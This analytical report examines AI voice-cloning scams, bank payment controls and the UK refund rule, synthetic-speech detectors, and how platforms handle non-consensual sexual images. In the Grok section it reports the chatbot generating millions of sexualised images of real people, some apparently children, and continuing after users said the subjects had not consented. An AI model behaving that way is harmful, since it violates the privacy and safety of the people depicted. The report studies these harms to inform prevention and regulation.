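Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, was about to wire money for his "son", supposedly in jail after a car accident, when his real son happened to call. Sharon Brightwell in Florida heard a voice she took for her daughter's and gave a courier $15,000 in cash. She discovered the fraud only when she reached her daughter afterwards.

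Fraudsters often forbid a call-back, apparently because they know it would defeat them. Consumer Reports collected the story of a victim in Massachusetts with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence. The caller, posing as a nephew, knew family details and pleaded with the victim not to call the nephew's father. Another victim, in New York, went to the bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller's warning that it was a scam, being sure the voice was the grandson's. A company can reduce this problem by making the call-back compulsory, so that an employee who insists on it is following a rule and not accusing the boss of lying.

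A call-back can fail if the criminal controls the real person's number. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades a phone company to move the number to their own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with more than 190,000 about phishing and spoofing. The more common problem is probably that the real person doesn't answer, so a legitimate payment has to wait.

The bank that receives the money can also check the account. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to an account that the FBI had already reported to the receiving bank in another case. That bank asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money. The receiving bank did not need to know how the fraudsters had deceived the city.

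Phone networks can make it harder to fake a number. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call begins adds a digital signature showing how confident the company is that the caller may use the number. The company delivering the call checks the signature and can label or block suspicious calls. The signature doesn't identify the speaker, and a call can lose it when crossing an older network. If Italy's networks had used such a system, it might have helped against the Crosetto calls, which appeared to come from ministry numbers, but it would not have covered the WhatsApp message to Molesini.

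### Voice as a login and synthetic-speech detection

Some banks and other companies identify customers by voice. Their systems store a numerical description of each customer's speech, compare new calls with it, and accept the caller if the two are similar enough. A good clone reproduces the features these systems measure. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) is one of several recent papers on the problem. Asking the caller to say a random phrase helps against old recordings, but Brookman reports that software can now replace a speaker's voice in real time. A voice match should therefore not be enough to authorise a payment.

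A synthetic-speech detector is meant to close this gap by estimating whether software produced the sound. Researchers usually report its accuracy as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a rate of 50 per cent.

In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors had equal error rates of 8 to 9 per cent on an established benchmark, ASVspoof 5, and 31 to 45 per cent on newer test sets built with neural codecs. A neural codec compresses speech into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it, and many recent speech generators use one to produce their output. Training the detectors on codec-based speech cut the rates on the new sets to between 10 and 22 per cent, but raised them on the old benchmark to between 52 and 68 per cent, which is worse than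 guessing.

Codecs can also compress genuine speech for transmission. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to treat a codec's traces as a sign of forgery may therefore flag a genuine recording from a voice-messaging app. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports experiments in which detectors did worse the more heavily the audio was compressed, and compression could make genuine speech look more like a fake.

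Phone audio is difficult for the same reason. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) trained a detector on clean recordings and tested it under seven codec and transmission conditions. The detector's equal error rate varied by 13 percentage points across these conditions. The rate for a version restricted to four simple voice features varied by only 3.4 points. The researchers do not consider this version accurate enough to use alone, but they value it because an investigator could explain its result in court, which is hard to do with a neural network's internal scores.

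Even the better of these error rates would be a problem for a bank. Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls a month, 100 of them use a cloned voice, and its detector has an equal error rate of 10 per cent. The detector would flag 90 of the clones and 9,990 genuine callers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A flag could still justify asking an extra security question, but not refusing the caller.

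Detectors also test only whether a voice is synthetic, while the bank needs to know whether the request is fraudulent. A human mimic therefore passes, and a customer who speaks through a synthetic voice because of a disability fails. Detectors are most useful when there is time to examine a recording, as in a police investigation. For the person on the phone, checking who is asking and where the money will go is more useful.

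### How much fraud uses AI?

In April 2026 the FBI published its first separate figures for fraud involving AI (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of all complaints to its online crime centre and 4 per cent of the losses.

These figures have no separate category for voice cloning. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, and they use AI for chat messages and false celebrity videos as well as voices. Businesses reported losing $30 million to AI-enabled business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect payments. That category includes requests made by cloned voice, but it received only 135 complaints. The €95 million (about $108 million) that left Fideuram is more than three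 times the $30 million that American businesses reported for the whole year.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI-related" if it mentions AI, whatever the type of crime. The count therefore depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. Someone who believes she spoke to her grandson's lawyer has no reason to mention a synthetic voice, and many victims never file a complaint. The count may also include cases that didn't involve AI, since a victim may mistake a good human impression for a synthetic voice.

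The FBI notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total. It sees the gap between that total and the figure for AI-related scams as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is probably true of some victims, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams used no AI.

Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams of every kind in 2025, according to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The FBI's figure of just over $5 million for distress scams comes from separate reports, and nobody knows how much of the $3.5 billion involved a cloned voice. A consent check at a voice company can affect only the losses that involve a cloned voice, while a call-back can also expose an impostor who uses his own voice.

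## Do banks' payment controls reduce scam losses?

Banks' payment controls work the same way whether a scammer used a cloned voice or his own, because the bank does not hear the call that persuades its customer to pay. The controls can therefore reduce losses from every kind of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, but their results show little about AI-enabled scams in particular. The most detailed evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the statistics do not separate scams that used AI from other APP scams.

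### How a bank screens a payment

Before a bank sends a customer's transfer, its software gives the payment a risk score. The software compares the payment with the customer's usual amounts and payees, and may also use information about the receiving account or how the customer is using the app. A first payment of £4,000 to an account opened last week would score much higher than the monthly rent. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), some firms have moved from limits on the amount to scores that also reflect the type of scam and the customer's risk.

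Depending on the score, the bank can let the payment through, show a warning, ask what the money is for, hold the payment while an employee rings the customer, or refuse it. Talking to the customer is often the most effective step, because many victims ignore warnings on a screen. It is also expensive, because some cases take several calls, sometimes lasting hours. Even then, the customer may refuse to believe it is a scam.

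The receiving bank looks for mule accounts, which fraudsters use to collect stolen money and pass it on. An account that takes payments from several strangers and empties within minutes is suspicious, and the bank can freeze it while some of the money is still there.

Two UK measures support these checks. Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. It covers about 99 per cent of transactions on Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud can also hold a payment for up to four business days instead of one.

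One firm added a display to its app that shows customers whether a call is really from the bank. Together with new detection rules, this contributed to a fall of more than 70 per cent in the bank-impersonation scams its customers reported, by the firm's own count.

### Why a deceived customer is harder to protect than a stolen card

When a criminal uses stolen card details, the bank has to establish whether the payer is the customer, which it can do by sending a code to the customer's phone. In APP fraud the customer makes the payment, typically from their usual phone, and will confirm it if asked. A transfer also carries less data than a card payment.

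UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, reports that in 2025 the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment. It gives no such rate for APP fraud. One large firm told Frontier Economics that, after expanding its fraud staff, it detected 53 per cent of attempted APP fraud by value before the payment was complete. Another firm called prevention "almost non-existent" for small, one-off purchases, because alerts on these would overwhelm its staff or hold up too many genuine customers. This is the base-rate problem described earlier.

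Payee checks work against only some scams. If a fraudster poses as a solicitor and gives the victim his own account details, the name on the account may not match, in which case the customer gets a warning. If he advertises a car that does not exist, the victim intends to pay him, so the names match. UK Finance's figures are consistent with this difference. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else cost £139 million in 2025, under a quarter of all APP losses, down from over half in 2020. Losses from scams in which the victim pays the intended person for something false rose by 35 per cent in a year to £437 million.

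A cloned voice is most obviously useful for impersonating an official or an employer, and UK Finance reports that losses from impersonation of banks, police and others, and from fake chief executives, all fell in 2025. This suggests that voice cloning did not drive the rise in UK losses, but the evidence is weak because banks classify scams by the story the victim believed, and fraudsters can also use AI to sell a fake investment.

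### The refund rule

Until October 2024, a victim's chance of a refund depended on their bank. Firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68 per cent of their customers' APP losses in 2023, and most others refunded 17 per cent. The firm that received the money generally paid nothing, even if it had opened the account for a criminal.

On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for most scam victims who pay a UK account through Faster Payments. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the victim, and it then recovers half from the receiving firm. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

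The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and can reject the claim if the customer took too little care. It can do neither if a vulnerability, such as an illness, materially affected the customer's ability to avoid the scam. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It would not have covered Fideuram, a large company that sent its money abroad.

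If Ruth, the aunt in the invented case, had sent £4,000 from one British bank to another, she would have lost at most £100 and the banks would have split the rest of the loss. The fraudster would still have the money unless one of the banks recovered it. In the refund rule's first year, sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of the claims they had to refund. The rule therefore reduces fraud only if having to pay refunds leads firms to stop more of it.

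### The Frontier Economics evaluation

The PSR commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether this had happened. The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics compared losses before and after it. It collected monthly figures from 19 firms that together handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments and scaled them up to the whole market.

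The baseline was April to December 2023. The PSR published the final rule that December, and Frontier Economics treated January to September 2024 as a transition in which firms may already have been preparing. It compared the baseline with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It dated each scam by the day of the payment and counted only those that victims reported within six months, because recent scams had had less time to come to light. In simplified form, its model was:

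monthly losses = a + b₁ × (transition) + b₂ × (after the rule) + seasonal adjustments for June to September + error

Here b₂ is the average monthly change from the baseline. The estimated fall was £6.1 million a month, or 21 per cent, which is £73 million a year. Other plausible transition dates and seasonal adjustments gave falls between £5.5 million and £7.7 million a month. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to these choices, but this kind of comparison cannot show what caused the fall.

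The main evidence that the rule reduced fraud comes from differences between firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule cut those rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. Firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from the new liability, but an unusually high rate also tends to fall back towards the average without any change in the rules. In interviews, one firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls, while others said it sped up existing plans.

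Some of the fall in losses came before the refund rule took effect. The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) puts losses at the 14 largest banking groups at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18 per cent less than a year earlier. Firms may have prepared early for the rule, or losses may already have been falling. Banks also gained the power to hold payments for longer three weeks after the refund rule began, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

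Frontier Economics assumed that losses would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. It considers this cautious because online payments were growing and AI was giving fraudsters better tools. But the losses reported by UK Finance had fallen from £583 million in 2021 to £460 million in 2023, so they might have kept falling anyway.

| Annual effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
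| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims handling and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Similar fall assumed for scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Growth in scams paid abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

The table leaves out refunds because firms paid out about as much as before, refunding a larger share of a smaller loss. Customers therefore received the whole £73 million benefit, and firms bore the extra costs. The cost estimates are rough because Frontier Economics extrapolated them from what 17 firms reported.

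The table also omits the cost of delays to honest customers, which the PSR had earlier estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the first net benefit gives a range of −£8 million to £23 million. But the table also puts no value on the distress that victims avoided, although Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule probably had a net benefit, but the financial gain is so small that, on money alone, whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on the assumptions.

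### Why UK Finance reports rising losses

UK Finance reports that authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's figure for the first half of 2026 as £316 million, up 22 per cent on a year earlier.

The difference in scope explains little of the conflict. UK Finance counts larger businesses, payments abroad and other payment systems, which Frontier Economics left out. But consumers' domestic losses through Faster Payments, the part of UK Finance's total closest to Frontier Economics' measure, also rose by 20 per cent, to £461 million.

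The dating of cases matters more, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. So many of the cases closed in 2025 must have begun before the rule. Investment scams account for £63 million of the £92 million rise in 2025.

Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total still rose by about 9 per cent in 2025, and its consumer Faster Payments figure was 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Frontier Economics found a similar rise when it sorted its own data by claim date, and considers the two sources consistent. Late reporting is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though, because victims had reported about 80 per cent of 2023 losses within six months.

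Part of the explanation may be that scams were increasing again by the end of the study. The number of scam payments averaged 34,700 a month over the rule's first year but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Many were small, and fraudsters had begun to split large payments to avoid alerts. Firms supplied their data in December 2025, less than six months after some of that summer's scams, so some may not have come to light yet and the latest losses may be too low. The longer losses keep rising, the less of the rise can come from scams that began before October 2024.

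Losses can also rise while controls improve if attempts rise faster. In its foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, records a 62 per cent increase in scam attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025. If that is typical, banks stopped a larger share of attempts than before. The rule probably helped reduce losses in its first year compared with 2023, but the evidence does not establish that losses are still lower.

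### Which refund rate is right?

Firms have refunded 88 per cent of losses according to the PSR (2026), 65 per cent according to Frontier Economics and 61 per cent according to UK Finance. All three figures can be correct because each is a share of a different total.

| Refund rate | Source | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | PSR | Losses in claims that firms accepted as covered by the rule | October 2024 to March 2026 |
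| 65% | Frontier Economics | Confirmed consumer losses through Faster Payments, including many that the rule excludes | January to September 2025 |
| 61% | UK Finance | All APP losses, including those of businesses and payments abroad | 2025 |

The PSR's rate measures how well firms follow the rule once they accept that it applies. Firms received about 438,300 claims in 18 months and treated 301,500 as covered. Some of the rest were disputes with genuine traders, such as a builder who did poor work, rather than scams.

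The PSR compares its 88 per cent with UK Finance's 2024 rate for personal accounts, 61 per cent. It warns that the two figures differ in scope, and the gap greatly exaggerates the improvement. On a consistent basis, Frontier Economics found a rise from 54 to 65 per cent. UK Finance's rate for personal accounts rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in 2025, though the 2025 figure includes many scams from before the rule.

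Whether a scam victim gets a refund still depends partly on their bank. Frontier Economics found that refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because firms record scams differently. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had taken too little care, while others rejected none for that reason.

### Honest customers and false claims

Firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many genuine payments they delayed, how long they held them or how many alerts were wrong, so nobody can calculate the false positive rate of UK payment controls. The evidence on wrongly delayed payments comes mostly from interviews. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried that delaying business payments could stop a company from paying its staff.

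The few available figures are indirect. One payment provider reported that the share of customers who completed a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank began asking customers to use a card reader for first payments to merchants. Another firm tripled its weekly fraud alerts and nearly tripled the value of the fraud it prevented. Each alert therefore prevented about as much fraud on average as before, but the firm did not say how many alerts flagged genuine payments.

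When branch staff suspect a scam, they can call the police under the Banking Protocol. UK Finance reports 12,034 such calls in 2025, which led to 136 arrests and kept £58.8 million from fraudsters. The figures do not show how many of the customers were making genuine withdrawals.

A wrongly frozen account does more harm than a delayed payment. A consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered when she lost access to it. UK Finance says that banks disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025, but does not say how many of them were innocent. Frontier Economics judged the risk of people losing access to banking to be limited, and some larger banks told it that they had not materially changed how they accept or monitor customers.

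The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. At most firms, complaints to the ombudsman equalled 1 to 2 per cent of scam claims, but at four firms outside the old voluntary code the figure was 4 to 13 per cent. Most customers who waited an extra day probably never complained, so the low number of complaints does not show that delays were rare.

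The refund rule gives firms a reason to be too cautious. A firm that lets a scam through may have to share the loss, while delaying a legitimate payment mainly harms the customer. A firm could therefore reduce its refund bill by holding many more payments, even if the delays harmed customers more than the prevented scams would have. Competition limits this because customers can switch to a bank that holds fewer payments.

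Banks had also worried that guaranteed refunds would encourage false claims. Firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims by value as proven false. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter at the 18 firms that supplied figures, but medium and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Firms say they cannot collect proof in five days, while consumer groups reply that firms can pause the deadline to investigate.

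There is also no good evidence that customers became careless. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, and only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule. One firm argued that a buyer on Facebook Marketplace has little reason to check a seller if the bank will cover the loss. This is plausible for small purchases, but the firm conceded that it could not prove the claim.

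### Where the fraud may have moved

Before the rule, fraudsters used smaller payment firms heavily. The PSR found that firms outside the 14 largest groups received 34 per cent of the value of APP fraud sent by customers of those groups, but only 19 per cent of their payments by value. Relative to the payments they received, the smaller firms took in about 2.2 times as much fraud as the large groups by value, and about 8 times as much by number of payments. In its summary, the PSR says the fraud rate by value was 41 times higher, which does not follow from these shares. At one firm, Guavapay, nearly 11 per cent of incoming transactions were scams, and the financial regulator stopped it from taking new customers.

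This pattern may have arisen because fraud moved away from large banks with stricter checks. The refund rule cannot have caused it, because the figures end on the day the rule began. The rule may have reversed some of the shift, since the firms with the most incoming fraud reduced it the most afterwards.

The signs of displacement after the rule are clearer for payments it does not cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses from scams paid to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scams paid between two accounts at the same firm grew from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though most were small. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were growing before the PSR finalised the rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect.

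Some of this growth would have happened anyway, and better controls may also have stopped some payments abroad, so it is unclear how much of the £39 million rise is displacement. If all of it is displacement, it cancels more than half of the £73 million fall.

### Should platforms and phone companies pay?

The banks' main objection is that refunds do not stop scams that begin outside the banks. UK Finance attributes 66 per cent of authorised push payment cases and 32 per cent of losses to online sources, and 17 per cent of cases and 28 per cent of losses to calls and texts. These shares are based on what victims remember, and the origin of a quarter of the losses is unknown. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially, and online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment. It argues that these companies profit from fraud while only banks have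 to refund customers.

UK Finance represents the firms that now pay, but the argument has merit. A platform can remove a fake investment advert before thousands of people see it, whereas a bank has to persuade each victim separately not to send the money. In one trial, intelligence shared by banks improved a large platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 per cent.

The argument does not show that banks should pay less. Only they can close mule accounts, and the evaluation suggests that liability gave many of them a reason to look harder. A law that made platforms pay would also require someone to establish which advert or message led to a payment, and platforms might respond by removing honest sellers.

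Australia and Singapore divide responsibility differently. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for breaches. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties but have no automatic right to a refund. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing, in which a fake website captures the victim's login details. The loss falls first on the bank if it neglected its duties, then on the phone company if it neglected its own, and otherwise on the victim. The framework does not cover payments that victims authorise themselves, so Ruth would get nothing under it.

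EU legislators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Under these rules, a bank must refund a customer deceived by someone impersonating that bank, and can recover the money from an online platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This refund right does not cover scams that imitate a relative's voice. None of the three schemes requires the company that supplied a cloned voice to share the loss.

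## What can platforms do once a harmful image exists?

A social media platform can remove a harmful image, block copies, close the account that posted it and refuse adverts for the apps that make such images. But it cannot take back an image that people have already seen and saved, whereas a bank can sometimes recover stolen money. This matters most for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Making one takes only an internet connection and a single photo, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

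### Reports, classifiers and hash matching

The person in the picture can report to the platform that she did not consent, which no software can detect from the image. But she has to know that the image exists, and the platform has to decide whether to believe her.

A classifier that estimates whether an image is sexual can flag an image without a user report, even if the image is new. It cannot tell whether the person shown consented, so a platform that allows adult content, as X does, cannot simply remove everything the classifier flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier would wrongly flag 10,000 of every 10 million lawful images.

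Hash matching compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known images. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture does. PDQ, a method that Meta published, shrinks the picture and turns its coarse pattern of light and dark into 256 bits. The platform then counts the bits that differ between two hashes. A resized copy usually differs from the original in a few bits, while unrelated pictures differ in about half of them. If the platform accepts up to 31 differing bits as a match, unrelated pictures will very rarely match.

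Platforms can share a list of image hashes without sharing the pictures. The British service StopNCII.org lets adults compute the hash on their own device, so participating companies can block the image without receiving it from the victim. According to Digital Watch, the British government wants victims to have to report an image only once, after which all platforms should remove it and block future uploads.

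Hash matching compares uploads with a list of known images, so it cannot catch a newly generated one. Running the same photograph through the same app twice may produce images different enough that the matching software treats them as unrelated. Journals have the same difficulty with generated blots. Hash matching therefore works best against repeated uploads of the same image, and someone has to find the first copy.

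Platforms can remove a harmful image, but only after the harm has begun, and they cannot delete copies people have saved to their phones. Suppose a pupil posts a fake nude of a classmate to a group on Monday evening, and the classmate reports it on Tuesday morning. A platform that takes 48 hours to act removes it on Thursday morning, after the group has had two and a half days to save it.

A platform can close the account that posted the image, but the person can often open another. Reporting him to the police is a stronger deterrent. According to Techdirt, a blog on technology and law, police have arrested several people for using the chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X.

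### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which belongs to the same group as X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Grok posted the results on X, so a single request both made an image and published it. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

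The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the New York Times and the research group AI Forensics each counted the images. CCDH, a British non-profit, gives the largest estimate, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes its work. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also gives the New York Times count, and Computer Weekly reports the one by AI Forensics.

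| Counted by | Material | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million Grok images | 11 days from 29 December | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million images |
| New York Times | Grok images posted on X | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 25 December to 1 January | 53% with people in "minimal attire", 81% of them women |

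CCDH's figure covers all images it defined as sexualised, including those showing swimwear or underwear, whether or not the people shown had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

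CCDH also estimated that about 23,300 of the images showed children. That estimate rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone is about 20 per cent either way, and the AI-assisted sorting adds more error. Vergnolle describes the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate and the definition was broad.

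At CCDH's rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 in 48 hours, so a platform that answered every report within two days would still have been far behind Grok's output.

### Restrictions on Grok

X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January. The paywall made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use the feature. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could still undress people after X added the blocks.

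None of the three counts runs past 9 January, so they cannot show how far the restrictions reduced the number of images. Particle.news reports CCDH's finding that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still available after the blocks, so the platform had failed to remove them. The tool also kept failing. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users told it that those people did not consent. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform. These reports show that the restrictions sometimes failed, but not how often.

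The Reuters result is also an exception to the missing-context argument, because the users supplied the context and Grok went ahead.

A group that runs both the generator and the platform can restrict the tool once it notices abuse on the platform. Vergnolle found little sign that X had prepared for this. None of its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

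### What regulators have decided

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. European regulators opened investigations instead. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission announced a case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

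Ofcom could investigate the platform more easily than the tool. Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet. If those images are pornographic, the act applies, but the service only has to check the user's age. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but that law applies to the user.

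Ofcom's case was still open on 14 October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom had found pornography on X that unverified accounts could reach under certain conditions, and that X had fixed this at once. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and made no finding on X's duties to children. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December either. X changed the tool within about two weeks of the first reports, while the two regulators have gone almost 11 months without ruling on whether it broke the law.

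### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, and the FTC began enforcing that requirement on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the requirement covers most sites and apps where users can post. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and a breach can cost $53,088.

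The platform must also remove copies, which the FTC describes as "known identical copies". Hash matching can find these. A second fake made from the same photograph is not a copy, so the victim would have to report it separately.

The best evidence that a legal duty speeds up removal predates the Act. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can be held liable, whereas X's nudity rule was at that time only its own policy. The experiment was small and covered one platform, but the difference is too large to be chance. Copyright is a poor substitute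 for a privacy law, though, because the copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may be the abuser.

Repeating that experiment now would be a good test of the Act. The evidence so far is mostly about reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked the reporting pages of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline, but a reporting page does not show how quickly platforms act on reports. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims where to complain when 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish their figures under the Act, which would show how many requests they receive and refuse.

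Its other concern is abuse of the process. Civil society groups warned Congress that people could use it to take down lawful material. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that platforms following the process are protected from claims over what they remove, even if the material turns out to be lawful. They have no similar protection if they wrongly leave an image up.

The threshold for acting on a flag, p > C / (H + C), shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose one in 1,000 wrongly refused requests leads to a fine, so that each costs the platform about $53 on average, and an ordinary post is worth ten cents to it. Removal is then cheaper whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Paying a moderator to investigate the request would cost more than the post is worth. Copyright law creates a similar incentive, but unlike the Take It Down Act, it gives the person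 who posted the material a formal way to object and penalises knowingly false notices.

A low threshold for removal is right if the platform has a working appeal, because a wrongly removed post can be restored but a victim cannot undo the spread of an image. Platforms also may not remove too much. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, argues that the Act's ambiguous requirements leave companies wide latitude, which could also mean doing very little. The predictions of excessive removal and of inaction are both still mostly untested.

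### Lawful images and innocent people

Platforms have wrongly removed images before. In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian newspaper's post of the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests, including one from the prime minister. The software or moderator had correctly recognised a naked child but misjudged the picture's purpose. A classifier could not detect that purpose, though an editor could explain it.

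Accusing someone of possessing child abuse material does much more damage than removing a post. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account, which held his email, photos and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused his appeal.

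These were new photographs, so a hash list could not have contained them. Google found them because it also uses a classifier, which can catch abuse that nobody has reported before. A platform that wants to detect new images must either accept more errors of this kind or have people with enough context review each flagged image before it closes an account.

Figures on such errors are scarce. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained some from the Irish police, who had received 4,192 referrals in 2020 from the American clearing house to which platforms report. The police confirmed 852 of them, about 20 per cent, as child abuse material and found that 471, or 11 per cent, were not. They neither confirmed nor ruled out the rest, for example because they could not establish the age of the person shown. At least 11 per cent of the referrals were therefore errors, though one country's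 figures from 2020 may not reflect platforms' error rates today.

As with Anthropic's account bans, a low rate of successful appeals would not prove that a platform makes few mistakes. The San Francisco case shows that a company can keep an account closed even after police found no crime, and some people are too ashamed of the accusation to contest it.

### Action against undressing apps

Removing images one at a time leaves in place the "nudifier" apps that make them. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that these apps earn up to $36 million a year. Closing one could prevent thousands of images from appearing on any platform. It would also do little harm to honest users, since the product's whole purpose is to undress people in photographs.

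| Action | Target | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection order, October 2025 | Clothoff, run from the British Virgin Islands | Ordered to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Australian regulator's warning, November 2025 | Three sites with 100,000 Australian visits a month | All three withdrew from Australia |
| US Justice Department seizure, June 2026 | Sites publishing fake nudes of famous women | The government took over their domains |
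| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Any such app or site available in the EU | One of the ten largest went offline |

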